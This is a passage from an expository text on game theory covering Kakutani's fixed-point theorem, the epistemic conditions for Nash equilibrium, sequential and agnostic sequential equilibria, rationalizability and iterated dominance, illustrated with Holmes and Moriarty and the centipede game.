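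With the original numbers, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time and Holmes escapes to the Continent 16% of the time. The remaining 36% of the time, the game ends as it does in Conan Doyle's story. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London, and recalled Morgenstern's suggestion that the trip was pointless. Carter objects that they confuse an average over possible outcomes with an actual outcome. Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and he should insist on playing the game out. The footnote's remark may have been a joke, but Carter is right that the trip matters, since nobody knows who has lost until the trains stop.

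### Kakutani's theorem

In the early 1950s John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. One of his proofs relies on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941.

In the simplest case of Kakutani's theorem, a continuous curve runs from the left side of a square to the right side. It must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point its height equals its distance from the left side, so the output equals the input. The theorem extends this to more dimensions and to rules that return a set of points instead of one. Suppose a rule F assigns to each point x of a set X a subset F(x) of X. Under four conditions, at least one point x belongs to its own F(x). In a game, X is the set of all combinations of mixed strategies, and F is the best-reply correspondence.

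- X is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, and has finitely many dimensions. (A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) A game meets this condition because each player has finitely many pure strategies and can mix them in any proportions.
- F(x) is never empty. Among finitely many pure strategies, at least one does as well as any other.
- F(x) is always convex. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of the strategies in the mixture, so any mixture of best replies is also a best reply.
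- F has a closed graph. This means that if some points approach x, and points chosen from their sets approach y, then y belongs to F(x). Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so a reply that is best all the way to the limit is still best at the limit.

In the Holmes story, X is a square with m along one side and h along the other. Moriarty's best reply is m = 1 when h is above 2/5, m = 0 when h is below 2/5, and any m when h is exactly 2/5. Holmes's best reply is h = 0 when m is above 3/5, h = 1 when m is below 3/5, and any h when m is exactly 3/5. On the square, the two sets of best replies form step-shaped lines that cross once, at the equilibrium. If the men can't randomise, X contains only the four corners of the square. That set isn't convex, and the game has no equilibrium.

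An equilibrium may also fail to exist because X is unbounded. Suppose Ann and Bob each build a tower, and each wants it to be exactly one metre taller than the other's. A player who misses this target loses the square of the error. Ann's best reply to a tower of height b is b + 1, and Bob's best reply to a tower of height a is a + 1, but no two heights satisfy both a = b + 1 and b = a + 1. Every other condition holds, because best replies are unique and change continuously, and the set of possible heights is closed and convex. If the town limits towers to 100 metres, it is an equilibrium for both players to build to the limit.

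### Which fixed point, and how players reach it

Kakutani's theorem proves that consistent expectations exist, but not that anyone will arrive at them. In the Holmes story, best replies lead away from the equilibrium. If Holmes thinks Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 0.61 instead of 0.6, his best reply is to get off at Canterbury for certain, which starts the cycle again.

A game may also have several fixed points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic foundations describes a version of the earlier coordination game in which up and left pays each player 2 instead of 1. Up and left and down and right are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, Ann plays up with probability 1/3 and Bob plays left with probability 1/3. The better option has to be the less likely one, since otherwise both players would strictly prefer it. Each player's expected payoff is then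 only 2/3, less than in either of the other equilibria, but the definition doesn't rule this equilibrium out.

Some classes of games avoid this problem. One is *tournament games*, which are symmetric contests, such as rock-paper-scissors, where one of any two different options beats the other. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) notes that these games always have exactly one equilibrium.

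### What the players would have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) look for the minimum that players must know for their expectations to form an equilibrium. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is a best reply to what the others actually do.

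Mixed equilibria need a different treatment, because a player may not know what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger assume that players don't randomise. They interpret a mixed strategy for Moriarty as Holmes's uncertainty about what Moriarty will do, which they call Holmes's *conjecture*. This answers an objection in Sakai's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games* (2021). Sakai can't imagine Moriarty, in desperate pursuit, drawing one of five lottery tickets to choose his station. Under this interpretation, Moriarty can choose a station without drawing lots, as long as Holmes assigns a probability of 3/5 to his choosing Dover.

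In 1973, the economist John Harsanyi suggested that players might be uncertain about each other's choices because each player's payoffs vary slightly with a mood the other can't see. Each may have a definite best choice in any given mood and still be unpredictable to the other. Harsanyi proved that for almost every mixed equilibrium, the odds of each choice approach the equilibrium odds as the moods' effect on payoffs shrinks.

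With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures. ("Know" here means "assign probability 1 to".) Suppose Bob thinks Ann might choose some action. He knows her payoffs, knows what she expects of him and knows that she is rational, so that action must be a best reply to what she expects. The same is true of any action Ann thinks Bob might choose. Each conjecture therefore contains only best replies to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires. Bob doesn't have to know that Ann knows any of this.

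With three or more players, two of them might disagree about what the third will do. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore assume a *common prior*, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because they have different information. They also assume that the conjectures are *common knowledge*: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Under these conditions, the other players all have the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

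It wouldn't be enough to assume directly that everyone agrees about how each player is likely to act. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, chooses between a guaranteed 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, independently of the other. The bet is then worth 1.5 on average, so Matt takes the 2.

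Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case, with a common prior, in which Matt thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4. The bet is now worth 2.25 to him, and he takes it. The players are all rational, know each other's conjectures, and agree that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. But Matt thinks Ann's and Bob's choices are correlated, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't allow. If the conjectures were common knowledge, the common prior would rule out this correlation.

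Rational players can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium because rationality requires only a best reply to one's own beliefs, which may be false. In the coordination game, if Ann is sure that Bob will play right and Bob is sure that Ann will play up, she plays down, he plays left, and both get nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry adds that even common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for players to reach a Nash equilibrium.

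The two-player theorem also requires each player to know that the other is rational. Suppose Holmes and Moriarty each expect the other to go to Dover, and each knows what the other expects. Moriarty rationally goes to Dover, and Holmes rationally gets off at Canterbury. But their conjectures aren't an equilibrium, since Holmes should not go to Dover if he expects Moriarty there. Moriarty can expect Holmes to go there only if he thinks Holmes is irrational.

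It isn't obvious how a player would come to know another player's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, though they caution against making too much of it. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul argue that the conditions are strong enough to cast doubt on Nash equilibrium, especially with more than two players. They object that a common prior refers to a stage before the players had any private information, even about their own strategies, and they doubt that such a stage exists. They recommend caution in applying Nash equilibrium until theories of learning or evolution provide a better foundation.

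This seems right for strangers who meet once, such as Holmes and Moriarty. The conditions are easier to believe where a convention already exists. People who drive on the right know what to expect from other drivers, but from experience rather than a fixed-point argument.

### Plans that nobody tests

In a sequential game, some expectations concern positions that the players never reach, so they never learn whether those expectations were correct.

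Ann takes at once in every Nash equilibrium of the four-move game. Suppose she sometimes passes at move 1. If Bob sometimes passed at move 2, Ann would have to take at move 3, because if she sometimes passed there too, Bob would take at move 4 and leave her with 2 instead of 3. But if Ann always takes at move 3, Bob gets 2 by taking at move 2 and only 1 by passing, so he always takes. Ann then gets 1 by taking at move 1 and 0 by passing, so she would not pass.

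This settles what happens but not what Bob plans to do. If Ann takes at once, Bob gets 0 whatever he plans, so all his plans are best replies. The only limit on his plan is that taking at once must be a best reply for Ann. Suppose Bob would pass at move 2 with probability b and take at move 4. Ann expects 3b if she passes once and then takes, and 2b if she passes twice, so taking at once is a best reply as long as b is no more than 1/3. If Bob would pass at move 4, the limit is 1/4, because Ann could then expect 4b from passing twice.

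Subgame perfection removes these extra equilibria by requiring a fixed point in every subgame. Bob takes at once in every fixed point of the subgame that starts at move 2. The requirement therefore rules out an empty promise here, just as it ruled out an empty threat in the ultimatum game.

### Beliefs after a deviation

Subgame perfection is less useful when players don't see all the earlier moves. Suppose Ann can stop the game, which gives her 2 and Bob 0, or hand Bob a sealed envelope containing a red or black card of her choice. Bob then names a colour and gets 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. Ann gets 3 if he says red and 0 if he says black, whichever card she chose.

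In one equilibrium, Ann hands over a red card and Bob says red. In another, she stops because Bob would say black. Subgame perfection can't rule out the second equilibrium, because Bob doesn't know which card Ann chose and so no subgame starts at his move. Saying black makes sense only if he would think the card was probably black, and Ann's strategy of stopping gives him no information about the card's color.

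Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore made beliefs part of the solution. An *assessment* consists of a strategy for each player, together with the probabilities that a player who has to move would assign to the positions they might be in. It is a *sequential equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- At every point where a player might have to move, the rest of the player's strategy is optimal, given the beliefs at that point and the other players' strategies.
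- The beliefs are *consistent* with the strategies. This means that one can obtain them by changing the strategies slightly so that every action has some positive probability, calculating beliefs from these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and then letting the changes shrink to zero.

The strategies limit which beliefs are consistent, and the beliefs determine which strategies are optimal, so the two must form a fixed point together. In the four-move game, players always know which point in the game they have reached, so the sequential equilibrium is the subgame-perfect one.

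In the envelope game, suppose Ann means to stop but by mistake hands over a black card one time in a hundred and a red card one time in ten thousand. If Bob receives an envelope, the probability that the card is black is 100/101, and it approaches 1 if the probability of a red mistake keeps shrinking faster than that of a black one. If the probability of a black mistake shrinks faster, Bob becomes almost sure that the card is red. Both beliefs are consistent, as are all those in between, so the equilibrium in which Ann stops is a sequential equilibrium.

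Consistent beliefs can also be hard to make sense of. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, disproved Kreps and Wilson's claim that such beliefs can always be derived from some alternative strategies the players might have been following. In their example, chance decides whether three players move in the order Ann, Bob, Carl or the order Carl, Bob, Ann, and nobody learns the order. In every equilibrium, Ann and Carl both plan to quit, so Bob never moves. But Bob's plan makes sense only if, on getting a turn, he would think that either of them might have moved before him. That requires both Ann and Carl to have some chance of continuing, whereas the equilibrium assumes that whichever of them moves after Bob will quit.

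Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that players' beliefs after a deviation can be largely arbitrary, even though their strategies must be optimal. These beliefs can't be conventions, since equilibrium play never reaches the points where they would matter. Milchtaich proposes *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy must be optimal under every belief that explains the unexpected situation without assuming unnecessary deviations.

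If Bob expected Ann to stop, he has two explanations for the envelope, that she deviated by choosing red or that she deviated by choosing black. Neither answer is right under both explanations, so no agnostic sequential equilibrium has Ann stopping. The equilibrium in which she hands over a red card survives, because Bob expects the envelope and knows what is in it.

Milchtaich proves that the agnostic sequential equilibria are exactly the strategy combinations that form a sequential equilibrium with every consistent set of beliefs. This is because every consistent belief is a weighted average of beliefs that assume no unnecessary deviations, and a strategy that is optimal under each of those is optimal under any average of them. Beliefs that assume no unnecessary deviations also avoid the conflict in Kreps and Ramey's example, since they never imply that someone will deviate again later.

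Some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. If Ann got 4 for stopping, for instance, she would stop whatever Bob planned, but no answer of his would be best under both explanations. Milchtaich handles such games by leaving Bob's answer open. The solution becomes a set of strategy combinations in which Ann always stops and Bob may say either colour, so it still predicts how the game ends. A theorist can exclude a strategy from such a set only if another strategy in the set always does at least as well.

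The agnostic approach can give much sharper predictions than the usual one. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow one. Ann knows which, and names a price for telling Bob, who may open only one box. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a more permissive relative of sequential equilibrium, allows Ann to earn anything from nothing to 50 cents. She may earn only 10 cents, for example, if Bob would take any other price as a sign that the dollar was in the blue box, refuse to pay and open that box. Under the agnostic approach, Ann can earn only 50 cents. If she unexpectedly asked for 30, Bob would still consider the two boxes equally likely, so he would pay, because paying would leave him with 70 cents and guessing would win him 50 on average.

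## Eliminating strategies that no rational player would use

In a Nash equilibrium the players' expectations match, but strangers such as Holmes and Moriarty may have no way to coordinate theirs. In separate papers in 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce asked what follows from the weaker assumption that players are rational and have common belief in rationality, but may be wrong about what the others will do. Strategies consistent with this assumption are called *rationalizable*.

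### Removing strategies round by round

To find the rationalizable strategies, one removes every strategy that no rational player would use, then does the same with what is left. Let A₀ be the set of all Ann's strategies and B₀ the set of all Bob's. If Aₙ and Bₙ are the sets that remain after n rounds, then:

- Aₙ₊₁ contains the strategies in Aₙ that are a best reply to some belief giving probability 1 to Bₙ.
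- Bₙ₊₁ contains the strategies in Bₙ that are a best reply to some belief giving probability 1 to Aₙ.

A strategy is rationalizable if it survives every round of elimination. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) gives a small game in which only one strategy for each player survives. Ann's payoffs are listed first.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays middle | Bob plays right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
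| Ann plays top | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann plays centre | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann plays bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first round eliminates Ann's strategy bottom, because top gives her a higher payoff whatever Bob does. It also eliminates Bob's strategy right, because middle always gives him a higher payoff. Ann's strategy centre survives this round because, if she were sure that Bob would play right, centre and top would both give her a payoff of 1, and no strategy would give her more.

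In the second round, Ann can no longer expect Bob to play right. Top gives her a payoff one higher than centre against both left and middle, so centre is eliminated. Left is not eliminated in this round, because Bob might still expect Ann to play centre, and left and middle give him the same payoff against centre. In the third round he can expect only top, against which left gives him 0 and middle gives him 1, so Ann plays top and Bob plays middle.

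Each round of elimination uses one more level of belief than the last. Ann avoids bottom because she is rational, and she avoids centre because she also believes that Bob is rational. Bob avoids left because he believes that Ann is rational and that she believes he is rational.

In *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, Zoble (2025) describes the same test as a contest between a defender and a challenger. The defender of a strategy names a belief that would make it a best reply. The challenger then picks a strategy that this belief allows the other player to use, and the defender has to justify that one too. A defender of centre has to claim that Ann expects Bob to play right, but cannot then name a belief that would make right a best reply for Bob. A strategy is rationalizable exactly when the defender can keep answering forever.

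In the Holmes story, the defender always has another answer because the best replies form a cycle. Moriarty might go to Dover because he expects Holmes there, Holmes might go there because he expects Moriarty to stop at Canterbury, and so on. Both stations are therefore rationalizable for both men. The endless chain of reasoning that troubled Morgenstern now justifies every choice in it, but it doesn't predict which station either man will choose.

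### Which beliefs count

The result of elimination can depend on what sort of beliefs the players may have. In another example from Apt's primer, Ann can bet on left, bet on right, or play safe. A bet gives her 2 if Bob plays the side she bet on and 0 otherwise, while playing safe always gives her 1. Bob always gets 1 from playing left. If he plays right, he gets 2 if Ann plays safe and 0 if she bets.

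Suppose Ann can play safe or bet on whether Bob will play left or right. If each player has to be certain of what the other will do, Ann always does better by betting on the move she expects than by playing safe. Once playing safe is eliminated, Bob has no reason to play right, so Ann bets on left. But if Ann may consider left and right equally likely, all three of her options are worth 1, and playing safe is a best reply. No strategy is then eliminated in the first round, so every strategy in the game is rationalizable.

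If playing safe had a payoff of only 0.9, either rule would eliminate it. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets has an expected payoff of 1 whatever Bob does, so this mixed strategy strictly dominates playing safe. In any finite two-player game, a strategy is not a best reply to any belief about the other player exactly when some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

A strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply. Zoble adapts Pearce's argument to prove the converse. Suppose that Ann's strategy s is never a best reply. We can define a new game in which her payoff is the amount she gains by not playing s, and Bob tries to make that gain as small as possible. This game has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Since s isn't a best reply to Bob's equilibrium strategy, Ann's equilibrium gain is positive. Bob can't reduce it by switching, so her equilibrium strategy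 does better than s against every strategy he has, which means s is strictly dominated.

With three or more players, a theorist also has to decide whether to allow a player to believe that the others' choices are correlated, as Matt believed the two coins were. Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* lists versions of the concept that differ on this point.

### The largest self-justifying set

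A collection of strategies is *self-justifying* if each strategy in it is a best reply to some belief in which the other players use only strategies from the collection. The four strategies in the Holmes story form a self-justifying collection. So do the strategies that players use in any Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the others' equilibrium strategies. The rationalizable strategies are the largest self-justifying collection.

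The proof relies on monotonicity, which Apt and Zvesper (2010), in *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games*, consider essential. Let T(S) be the strategies that remain after one round of removal from the collection S. T is *monotone*, meaning that if S is part of a larger collection S′, then T(S) is part of T(S′). Any belief about the strategies in S is also a belief about strategies in S′, so a strategy that was justified in S is still justified in S′. A collection is self-justifying when T removes nothing from it.

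In 1955, the logician Alfred Tarski proved a theorem about monotone procedures on any *complete lattice*, an ordered system where every set of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Collections of strategies, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice. According to the theorem, a monotone procedure always has a largest fixed point, which one can reach by starting with all strategies and applying the procedure repeatedly.

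For rationalizability, repeated elimination leaves the largest self-justifying collection of strategies. Each strategy in a self-justifying collection is justified by a belief that the other players will use strategies from the same collection. No round can remove any of them, because those beliefs involve only strategies that are still available, so every self-justifying collection survives. When a further round would remove nothing, the remaining strategies are themselves self-justifying and contain every other such collection, so they form the largest one.

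Unlike Kakutani's theorem, Tarski's requires only monotonicity and identifies a particular fixed point. This fixed point may contain many strategies. It may be empty in an infinite game, but in a finite game it contains at least one strategy for each player, since some strategy must be best against any given belief.

### Common belief in rationality

Common belief in rationality is an infinite list of conditions, but it also has a fixed-point definition. Apt and Zvesper start with a set of *states*, each of which specifies what every player does and which states each player considers possible. An *event* is a set of states. A player believes an event if it contains every state that the player considers possible. Let B(E) be the event that everyone believes E. Common belief in E then means that B(E), B(B(E)) and so on all hold.

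An event F is *evident* if everyone believes F whenever it happens, that is, if F is part of B(F). There is common belief in E at a state exactly when that state belongs to an evident event F that is part of B(E). For example, suppose that whenever Ann and Bob sit at a table with a lit candle between them, both believe that they are in this situation and that the candle is lit. Then both believe that both believe the candle is lit, and so on without end, so there is no need to check each level separately.

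With this definition, one can prove that players who are rational and have common belief in rationality might choose exactly the rationalizable strategies. Zoble calls a version of this result the Fundamental Theorem of Epistemic Game Theory. It has to assume rationality as well as common belief in it, because a common belief can be false.

Suppose first that the players are rational and have common belief in rationality, and let F be the evident event behind this common belief. Let W be the set of states in F at which everyone is rational. At any state in W, the players believe both F and that everyone is rational, so they consider only states in W possible. Each player's strategy is therefore a best reply to a belief that the others play strategies they choose somewhere in W. As long as all the strategies chosen in W remain, each is still a best reply to such a belief, so none is ever eliminated.

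For the other direction, we can invent a *type* of player for each surviving strategy. The type plays that strategy, has a belief that justifies it, and thinks that an opponent who plays a given strategy is the type that goes with it. Every type is rational and is sure of facing another of these types, so rationality is common belief. In the Holmes story this gives four types. One type of Moriarty goes to Dover because he is sure that Holmes is going there, and he is also sure that Holmes is doing so because Holmes is sure Moriarty will stop at Canterbury. In any pairing of a Moriarty type with a Holmes type, exactly one is wrong about the other.

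Apt and Zvesper's proof covers any monotone standard of rationality, under which an acceptable strategy stays acceptable when the player considers more of the others' strategies possible. The proof also covers games with infinitely many strategies, as does Apt's earlier *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2007). Both papers represent a belief as a set of possibilities without probabilities, which makes infinite games easier to handle.

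### The order of removal

When strictly dominated strategies are removed from a finite game until none remain, the result is the same whether each round removes all of them or only some. For example, suppose two sellers each choose one of 11 places in a row, with one customer at each place, and every customer goes to the nearer seller. The two end places are strictly dominated by the places next to them. Once the ends are removed, the same is true of the new ends, and after five rounds both sellers choose the middle. Removing the places on the left before those on the right would lead to the same result.

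In 1990, Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel, and independently Stegeman, proved that the order in which players' strictly dominated strategies are removed from a finite game does not affect the final result. Apt (2018), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, derives this from Newman's lemma, a 1942 result about step-by-step reductions. According to the lemma, all sequences of steps end in the same place if no sequence goes on forever and any two alternative steps can lead on to a common position. Removal in a finite game has to stop. Alternative removals can also always lead to the same reduced game, because a strictly dominated strategy stays strictly dominated after other removals. Even if the strategy that dominated it has gone, something that dominated that one remains.

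Weak dominance is different, as another game from Apt's primer shows.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays middle | Bob plays right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann plays top | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Left weakly dominates both middle and right, since it pays Bob 1 against top and he gets nothing in every other case.

- If we remove middle and right together, Ann gets 0 whatever she does, so both her strategies stay.
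- If we remove only right, top weakly dominates bottom. Removing bottom and middle leaves top and left, and Bob gets 1.
- If we remove only middle, bottom weakly dominates top. Removing top and right together leaves bottom and left, and both players get 0.

Eliminating weakly dominated strategies can even remove the only equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose that Ann wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and loses 1 to him if they don't, but either player can also stand a coin on its edge, in which case both lose 1. If both choose the edge, neither can gain by switching, and this is not true of any other pair of pure strategies. But the edge is weakly dominated for both players, and once it is eliminated, one player would gain by switching from any remaining pair of pure strategies.

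Weak dominance, however, isn't monotone. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is not weakly dominated by any pure or mixed strategy exactly when it is a best reply to a *cautious* belief, one that gives positive probability to every strategy the opponent has left. Removing strategies creates new cautious beliefs. For example, being certain that Ann will play top isn't cautious while bottom is still available, but it is once bottom has been removed. Apt and Zvesper therefore conclude that their theorem doesn't cover weak dominance. They point to two other ways of justifying it, one of which gives players several levels of probability, so that they can regard a strategy as infinitely unlikely without ruling it out.

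Marx and Swinkels found in 1997 that, in some finite games, the order of eliminating weakly dominated strategies may affect which strategies remain but not the possible payoffs. This holds if, whenever a player is indifferent between two strategies given what the others do, everyone else is indifferent as well. Games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss meet this condition.

### Games with infinitely many strategies

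When there are infinitely many strategies, removal may not be finished even after infinitely many rounds. Zoble gives a family of examples, one of which works like a card game. Ann and Bob each name a card. The white cards and the black cards are each numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and every black card is higher than every white one. A player gets 1 for naming the higher card and 0 otherwise.

White 0 can never win, and whatever Ann believes about Bob, some other card has a chance of winning, so we eliminate white 0 in the first round. White 1 then beats none of the remaining cards, so we eliminate it in the second round, and so on. After all the finite rounds, which take us to round ω, only the black cards remain. Black 0 has survived because it beats every white card. With no white cards left, we eliminate it in round ω + 1, followed by black 1 and then the rest, until no cards remain.

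In every finite round, Ann could justify black 0 by expecting some white card that was still there, but every white card is eventually removed. The economist Barton Lipman drew attention to this problem in the 1990s with a two-player game in which round ω + 1 removes strategies that survive every finite round. Such late removals can't happen if each player's set of strategies is compact, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included, and the payoffs are continuous. Zoble shows that some of the beliefs that justify a strategy in successive rounds then approach a limit, which justifies the strategy after all the finite rounds.

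Which strategies survive can also depend on whether a player may compare a strategy with ones already eliminated. In an example from Apt's study of rationalizability, two firms with no costs each set a price above 0 and no higher than 100. The firm with the lower price, p, sells 100 − p units, and firms with equal prices share the sales. Suppose that each firm is certain of the other's price. If the rival charges more than 50, the best price is 50. If the rival charges 50 or less, there is no best price, because a firm always does better by undercutting its rival by an even smaller amount, so only 50 survives the first round.

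If the firms now consider only the remaining prices, 50 is the only choice and the process stops. Apt attributes this version to Pearce. In Bernheim's version, the firms still compare 50 with every original price. Charging 49 against a rival's 50 brings in 49 × 51 = 2,499, while matching the rival brings in only 1,250. So 50 is eliminated too, and no price is rationalizable. Apt argues that Bernheim's version is the meaningful one because it is monotone. It does seem odd that a firm would forget it could charge 49. The two versions give the same result if every belief has a best reply in the original game.

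Crescenzi (2026), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, studies the same question for strict dominance by pure strategies. In *nested* removal, a strategy can be removed only if another strategy that is still present dominates it. In *universal* removal, it can also be removed if a strategy that was removed earlier dominates it. Suppose a single player picks a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number. Every choice is strictly dominated because a higher one is always available, so universal removal leaves nothing. Nested removal, however, could first remove every number above ½, since a higher number dominates each of them, and then every number below ½. Only ½ would remain, with no other number present to dominate it. The same method could leave any other number instead.

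Crescenzi shows that the two procedures have the same results if and only if every set in which nested removal can end is *completely bounded*. A set of remaining strategies is completely bounded if, whenever any strategy in the original game dominates one of them, some undominated strategy also dominates it. In the one-player game, {½} is not completely bounded, because every number that dominates ½ is dominated by a higher one. The condition holds in all finite games and in games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs.

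Checking whether the order of nested removal matters does not always reveal the problem, as a counterexample from Crescenzi shows. Ann picks from 0, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, or 1. Bob picks from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, or 1. Each receives the lower of the two numbers, except that both get nothing if both pick 1. At the start, only Ann's 0 is dominated. Once it is removed, only Bob's 1/2 is dominated, then only Ann's 2/3, and so on. Nested removal can therefore proceed in only one order, and it ends with both players picking 1 and getting nothing. Universal removal also discards 1, since any smaller positive number would be better against an opponent who picks 1.

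### Where set theory comes in

The proof of the second half of the theorem about common belief constructed a type for each surviving strategy. This is easy in a finite game, but in an infinite game a type must also assign a probability to each belief the other player might hold, and such probabilities don't always exist.

To show this, Zoble constructs a game in which Ann and Bob each pick a number from 0 to 2. Let A be some set of numbers between 0 and 1. The payoffs make a number in A a best reply only if the player is certain that the other will pick 1. Any other number from 0 to 1 is a best reply only if the player thinks the other's number is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The numbers above 1 are side bets, which are never best replies but do better than the numbers from 0 to 1 against any other belief. Every number from 0 to 1 is rationalizable, since each is a best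 reply to some belief that the other player will pick a number in that range.

Suppose Ann picks a number outside A because she thinks Bob's number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If she believes he is rational, she must think that if his number is in A, he is certain she will pick 1, and otherwise he is not. So the probability she assigns to his being certain of this must equal the probability that a random number falls in A. But some sets are so irregular that this probability is undefined. If A is one of these *non-measurable* sets, the belief Ann needs doesn't exist, and her rationalizable choice is incompatible with common belief in rationality.

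To prove that non-measurable sets exist, mathematicians use the *axiom of choice*, which allows them to pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule. This axiom is one of the standard axioms of set theory, so under those axioms the theorem fails for some games with bounded payoffs. Zoble also finds a counterexample that doesn't depend on such an irregular best-reply relation but assumes the *continuum hypothesis*, according to which no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms neither prove nor disprove this hypothesis.

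Other axioms give the opposite answer. The *axiom of real determinacy* states that in every infinite game where two players take turns naming real numbers and one of them wins, one player has a winning strategy. This axiom contradicts the axiom of choice, but it makes every set of real numbers measurable, and Zoble proves that it makes the theorem true for all games with bounded payoffs and a broad class of strategy sets. Such a theorem can hold without contradiction if and only if one can consistently assume that there is an *inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size so large that its existence can't be proved from the standard axioms.

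This problem probably affects few applications. Itai Arieli proved in 2010 that the theorem holds for bounded, continuous payoffs even when the strategy sets aren't compact, and Zoble extends this result to many discontinuous payoffs without unusual axioms.

### The four-move game as a table

We can apply these methods to the four-move game by writing it as a table of strategies. A player who takes at the first opportunity gets the same result whatever they planned to do later, so the table needs only three rows and three columns.

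| | Bob takes at move 2 | Bob passes, then takes at move 4 | Bob passes twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann takes at move 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ann passes, then takes at move 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Ann passes twice | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

Strict dominance eliminates no strategies here. Each of Ann's strategies is the best reply to one of Bob's, and Bob's first two strategies are best replies to Ann's last two. Bob's plan to pass twice is also a best reply if he is certain that Ann will take at move 1, since all his plans then give him the same payoff.

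Every strategy is therefore rationalizable, and all five endings are compatible with common belief in rationality before the game starts. Ann might pass twice because she expects Bob to do the same, and she can still think him rational because he might be certain that she will take at once. This conclusion depends on judging Bob's plan only by his beliefs before the first move. Other versions of rationalizability also consider what he would believe at move 4, after seeing Ann pass twice.

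Removing weakly dominated strategies gives a definite answer. Bob's plan to pass twice is the first to go. The other removals follow the steps of backward induction. Ann's plan to pass twice goes next, then Bob's plan to wait for move 4, and finally Ann's plan to pass once, so she takes at once. Each player's five payoffs are all different, so a player is indifferent between two strategies only when both lead to the same ending. The game therefore meets Marx and Swinkels's condition, so every order of removal leads to the same result.

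This answer is more secure than its justification. The procedure eliminates Bob's plan to pass twice because he gives some probability to Ann's passing twice, but the next step eliminates that strategy of Ann's. By the end, Bob should expect Ann to take at once, and if he were certain that she would, he would have no reason to prefer one plan over another.

Iterated weak dominance can reproduce backward induction in finite games where no player gets the same payoff from two endings. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, extend this result to games that have infinitely many positions but always end. They require that each subgame have a subgame-perfect equilibrium and that all such equilibria of a given subgame give the same payoffs. Under these conditions, some sequence of removals leaves only strategies that lead to the equilibrium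 payoffs.

Removing strategies can fail to isolate the equilibrium even when the game as a whole has only one. Take the ultimatum game again, but suppose that Bob can respond only if Ann claims all 100, and that she automatically gets any smaller amount she claims. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, she still claims 100 and he accepts. But no removal can rule out his rejecting the claim, since accepting and rejecting always pay him the same.

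Apt and Simon apply their result to an infinite centipede game, in which Bob first picks any even number and the players then play a centipede game with that many moves. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann takes at her first turn. Apt and Simon solve the component games one after another, which takes infinitely many rounds, and only then turn to Bob's opening choice, so their method needs more than ω rounds. They show that their own sequence of removals needs this many rounds, but not that the game itself does, as they claim. Working on all the component games at once would seem to finish by round ω.

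## What an unexpected move does to the assumption of rationality

Common belief in rationality before the first move is compatible with all five endings of the four-move game. Backward induction leaves only one because it also assumes that if Ann passed at move 1, Bob would still expect her to act rationally at move 3. But by the same argument, a rational Ann takes at move 1. If Bob gets a turn, he has just seen her do something the argument ruled out, and it isn't obvious why he should still believe she is rational.

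### The backward induction paradox

Suppose Bob starts the game assuming that both players are rational, that both believe this, that both believe that both believe it, and so on. By backward induction, he should take if Ann passes. But Ann could have worked this out before she moved, and she would then have taken at once. If she passes instead, at least one of Bob's assumptions is false.

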